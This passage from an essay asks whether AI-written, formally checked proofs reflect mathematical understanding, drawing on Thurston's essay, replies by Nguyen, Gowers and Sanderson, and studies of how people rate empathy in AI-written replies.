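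The finished proof reveals little about how well the model chooses what to try, because a checker lets a developer discard failures and publish successes. Leech and colleagues compare OpenAI's 372 results with the roughly 4,000 problems the model tried, and only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A low success rate doesn't mean poor understanding, since most mathematicians never solve a famous problem. But the failed attempts might show whether the model had at least recognized what made a problem hard. Researchers could also drop one hypothesis from a theorem the model has proved and ask it for a counterexample or a repaired proof, either of which Lean could check.

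### Thurston's account of progress

The signatories' view of mathematics has a well-known precedent in William Thurston's *On proof and progress in mathematics*, from the 1990s. Thurston, himself a Fields Medallist, argued that it is a mistake to begin by asking how mathematicians prove theorems, and preferred to ask how they advance human understanding of mathematics. He observed that people new to computers may print out the first 10,000 primes and then realise that they didn't want the list. He thought the controversy over the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with a massive computation, had little to do with doubts about the proof. In his view, people wanted to understand why four colours are enough for any map.

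Thurston's discussion of the derivative shows what a formal proof can leave out. One can think of a derivative as the slope of a tangent, as an instantaneous speed, as the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point, or as what the curve looks like under increasing magnification. He recalls absorbing each as something new and working to reconcile it with the others. When people translate them into precise formal definitions, the differences start to disappear. A proof in the proof assistant Lean requires only one definition, but a student who knows only that definition may not know when to use it.

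Thurston also describes how, as a young man, he settled major questions about foliations, a topic in geometry, faster than others could absorb his proofs. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying the subject. He says plenty of interesting questions remained. He blames his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and the lack of credit left for anyone else. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he sent out notes in which he tried to convey how he thought. The mailing list grew to about 1,200 people, many of whom ran seminars on the notes.

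Thurston's account relies on his own memory of two fields, and he was defending his own work. People often forget that Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had described one of his main results as a "grand insight" with insufficient hints and a proof he never fully published, as *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) recalls. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn replied that understanding comes on many levels, and that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. *As Thurston Says*, by Gila Hanna and Brendan Larvor, contrasts his much-cited essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use computers and describe a very different practice.

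Still, the foliations story describes how correct theorems can reduce what people understand, even without AI. Releasing hundreds of a model's proofs in a day could have the same effect on many fields at once. Cohn says current models solve problems much better than they explain the solutions, which are often cryptic and full of needless calculation. He adds that mathematicians get less credit for cleaning up a discovery than for making it. If he is right, the AI-written proof of local smoothing may contain ideas that people could learn from, but few have a career reason to extract them.

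### Nguyen and Gowers reply

In the first response that Proofs and Prompts published, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a valid proof, keeps changing. Geometric construction gave way to symbolic calculation, and later came computer-assisted proofs and the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb. Mathematicians already build on theorems they haven't fully understood, so he regards building on formally verified machine proofs as an addition to their methods.

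Nguyen is right that no mathematician has ever understood everything she used. But for each part of the classification, somebody once understood it well enough to write it down, even though that understanding was spread across many people. When an AI writes a proof and Lean checks it, there may be parts that no person has ever understood. If Nguyen means that mathematicians will come to call this understanding too, they will have changed what the word means and will still lack the kind of understanding they had before.

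Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, but in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) he objects to ranking understanding above problem-solving. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others want to understand in order to solve problems. He thinks it has been good to have both kinds, and he doesn't want to tell a large fraction of his colleagues that their temperament is wrong.

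His objection is about what mathematicians should want, and it does not affect the argument about the proxy. Someone who cares only about solutions can agree that they are no longer good evidence of what people understand, though she will mind this less.

Gowers also gives an example of understanding that would never appear in a list of solved problems. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the differences between cubes. From 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 he would have got 7, 19, 37, 61, then 12, 18, 24, and then 6, 6. He found that repeated differences of nth powers always end in the constant n!, which for cubes is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He made no progress on Fermat's Last Theorem, but when he later studied difference sequences, he understood them much better for having played with them. If people stop attempting problems because a machine will solve them first, they lose this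 kind of understanding as well, even if the machine's proofs are very clear.

If proofs no longer show that people understand, mathematicians need something else to reward. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026), who makes popular videos about mathematics, proposes "motivated explanations", which explain how anyone would think of an idea. They can begin with a wrong but natural attempt, and they introduce a definition only once the reader can see the problem it solves. He admits that no software will ever check such explanations as Lean checks proofs. Readers can check whether they see where each idea comes from, though fluent writing can mislead them about that too.

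### Understanding a person

A mathematician who follows the local smoothing proof may understand everything about it. Many people think that someone who followed an explanation of grief or love in the same way would still be missing something. Chen and colleagues allow that understanding a person may involve a different sense of the word than understanding a programming language. They also note that some recent philosophers consider the conscious experience of imagining essential to understanding.

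The argument that understanding requires experience starts from the premise that understanding a widow's grief means knowing what it is like for her. Nobody can know that without having felt grief, or something close enough to imagine it from. On this view, if a language model has felt nothing of the kind, it doesn't understand her grief, however well it talks about it.

The first step covers only part of what we mean by understanding a person. Suppose the widow keeps paying for her husband's phone so that she can hear his voicemail greeting. Someone who understands her will see why, and will know not to let a helpful son cancel the contract. A friend who has never lost anyone could see this, while a widower who felt mostly relief when his wife died after a long illness might miss it. Experience often helps people see such connections, but they can also learn them by listening, and a model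 might learn them from what she writes. Experience more plausibly matters for knowing what the grief feels like. As with redness, a system might know how everything around the feeling fits together and still not know what the feeling is like.

In 2024 Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak had people describe a situation they were dealing with and then read a reply from either a person or an AI. The AI's replies made people feel more heard, and the AI was better at detecting their emotions. But people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI. In 2025 Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues reported nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote every reply and the researchers varied only whether the replies were labeled as human or AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them.

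Dariya Ovsyannikova and colleagues found in 2025 that readers rated AI replies as more compassionate than people's replies, even when they knew which replies came from AI. But the replies were written to someone else, so the readers may have cared less about who wrote them.

When only the label on a reply changes, the drop in ratings cannot come from a worse fit with the person's situation. The studies therefore show that people valued the replies less, but they are not evidence that the AI understood less. Rubin, Perry and colleagues' results also support this reading, because the effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings and caring about her.

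But the participants weren't necessarily being irrational. "I feel for you" is false if the writer feels nothing, so knowing who wrote it helps readers judge whether to believe it. A friend also gives up time to reply, which is part of what makes the reply comforting. People may be right to value an AI's sympathy less, even if they are wrong to infer that it has misunderstood them.

Feeling heard is also an unreliable measure of being understood, since a warm and fluent reply could make someone feel heard even if it misunderstands her. A better test would compare the AI's inferences about her feelings with her own account of them. First-person evidence is hard to avoid here because her feelings are what the AI is supposed to understand.

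### When performance is enough

If an AI system is a tool, it seems reasonable to ask only whether it works. Nguyen compares solving famous problems to finding longitude, which once took enormous effort and won large prizes. Atomic clocks and GPS now do it for us, and few people regret losing the skill.

A driver can use GPS without understanding it, but its designers had to know that relativity makes the satellites' clocks gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels over 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction the system would soon be useless. The driver can rely on results alone because the designers understood the conditions she drives in and millions of other drivers have tested the system in them.

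A checked result is less often enough for someone using a new theorem, who, as Srivastava points out, has to know what its hypotheses mean and when they hold. An engineer who applies a theorem about smooth surfaces to a surface with a sharp corner may get a wrong answer, even if Lean has verified the theorem. Cohn goes further and argues that understanding and usefulness are inseparable, because people who lack crucial understanding can't work out which question to ask. That is too strong for the driver, who knows where she wants to go, but plausible for research, where finding the right question is often most of the work.

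Performance also isn't enough when people want understanding itself. A student who hands in a perfect proof from an AI has not learned the subject. A widow might be glad of a chatbot that calms her at night, and she can judge it by whether she feels calmer. But if she wants her son to understand her loss, he can't give her that by sending a message the chatbot wrote, even if it is better than what he would have written.

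Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives practical reasons for keeping human understanding at the centre of mathematics, since people who understood the new ideas could use them in many ways. He makes an exception for anyone happy to let AI understand and apply the ideas as well. Someone who does this relies on the AI to notice when a theorem doesn't apply or a question is the wrong one, and if no person understands the mathematics, she needs good evidence that the AI does.
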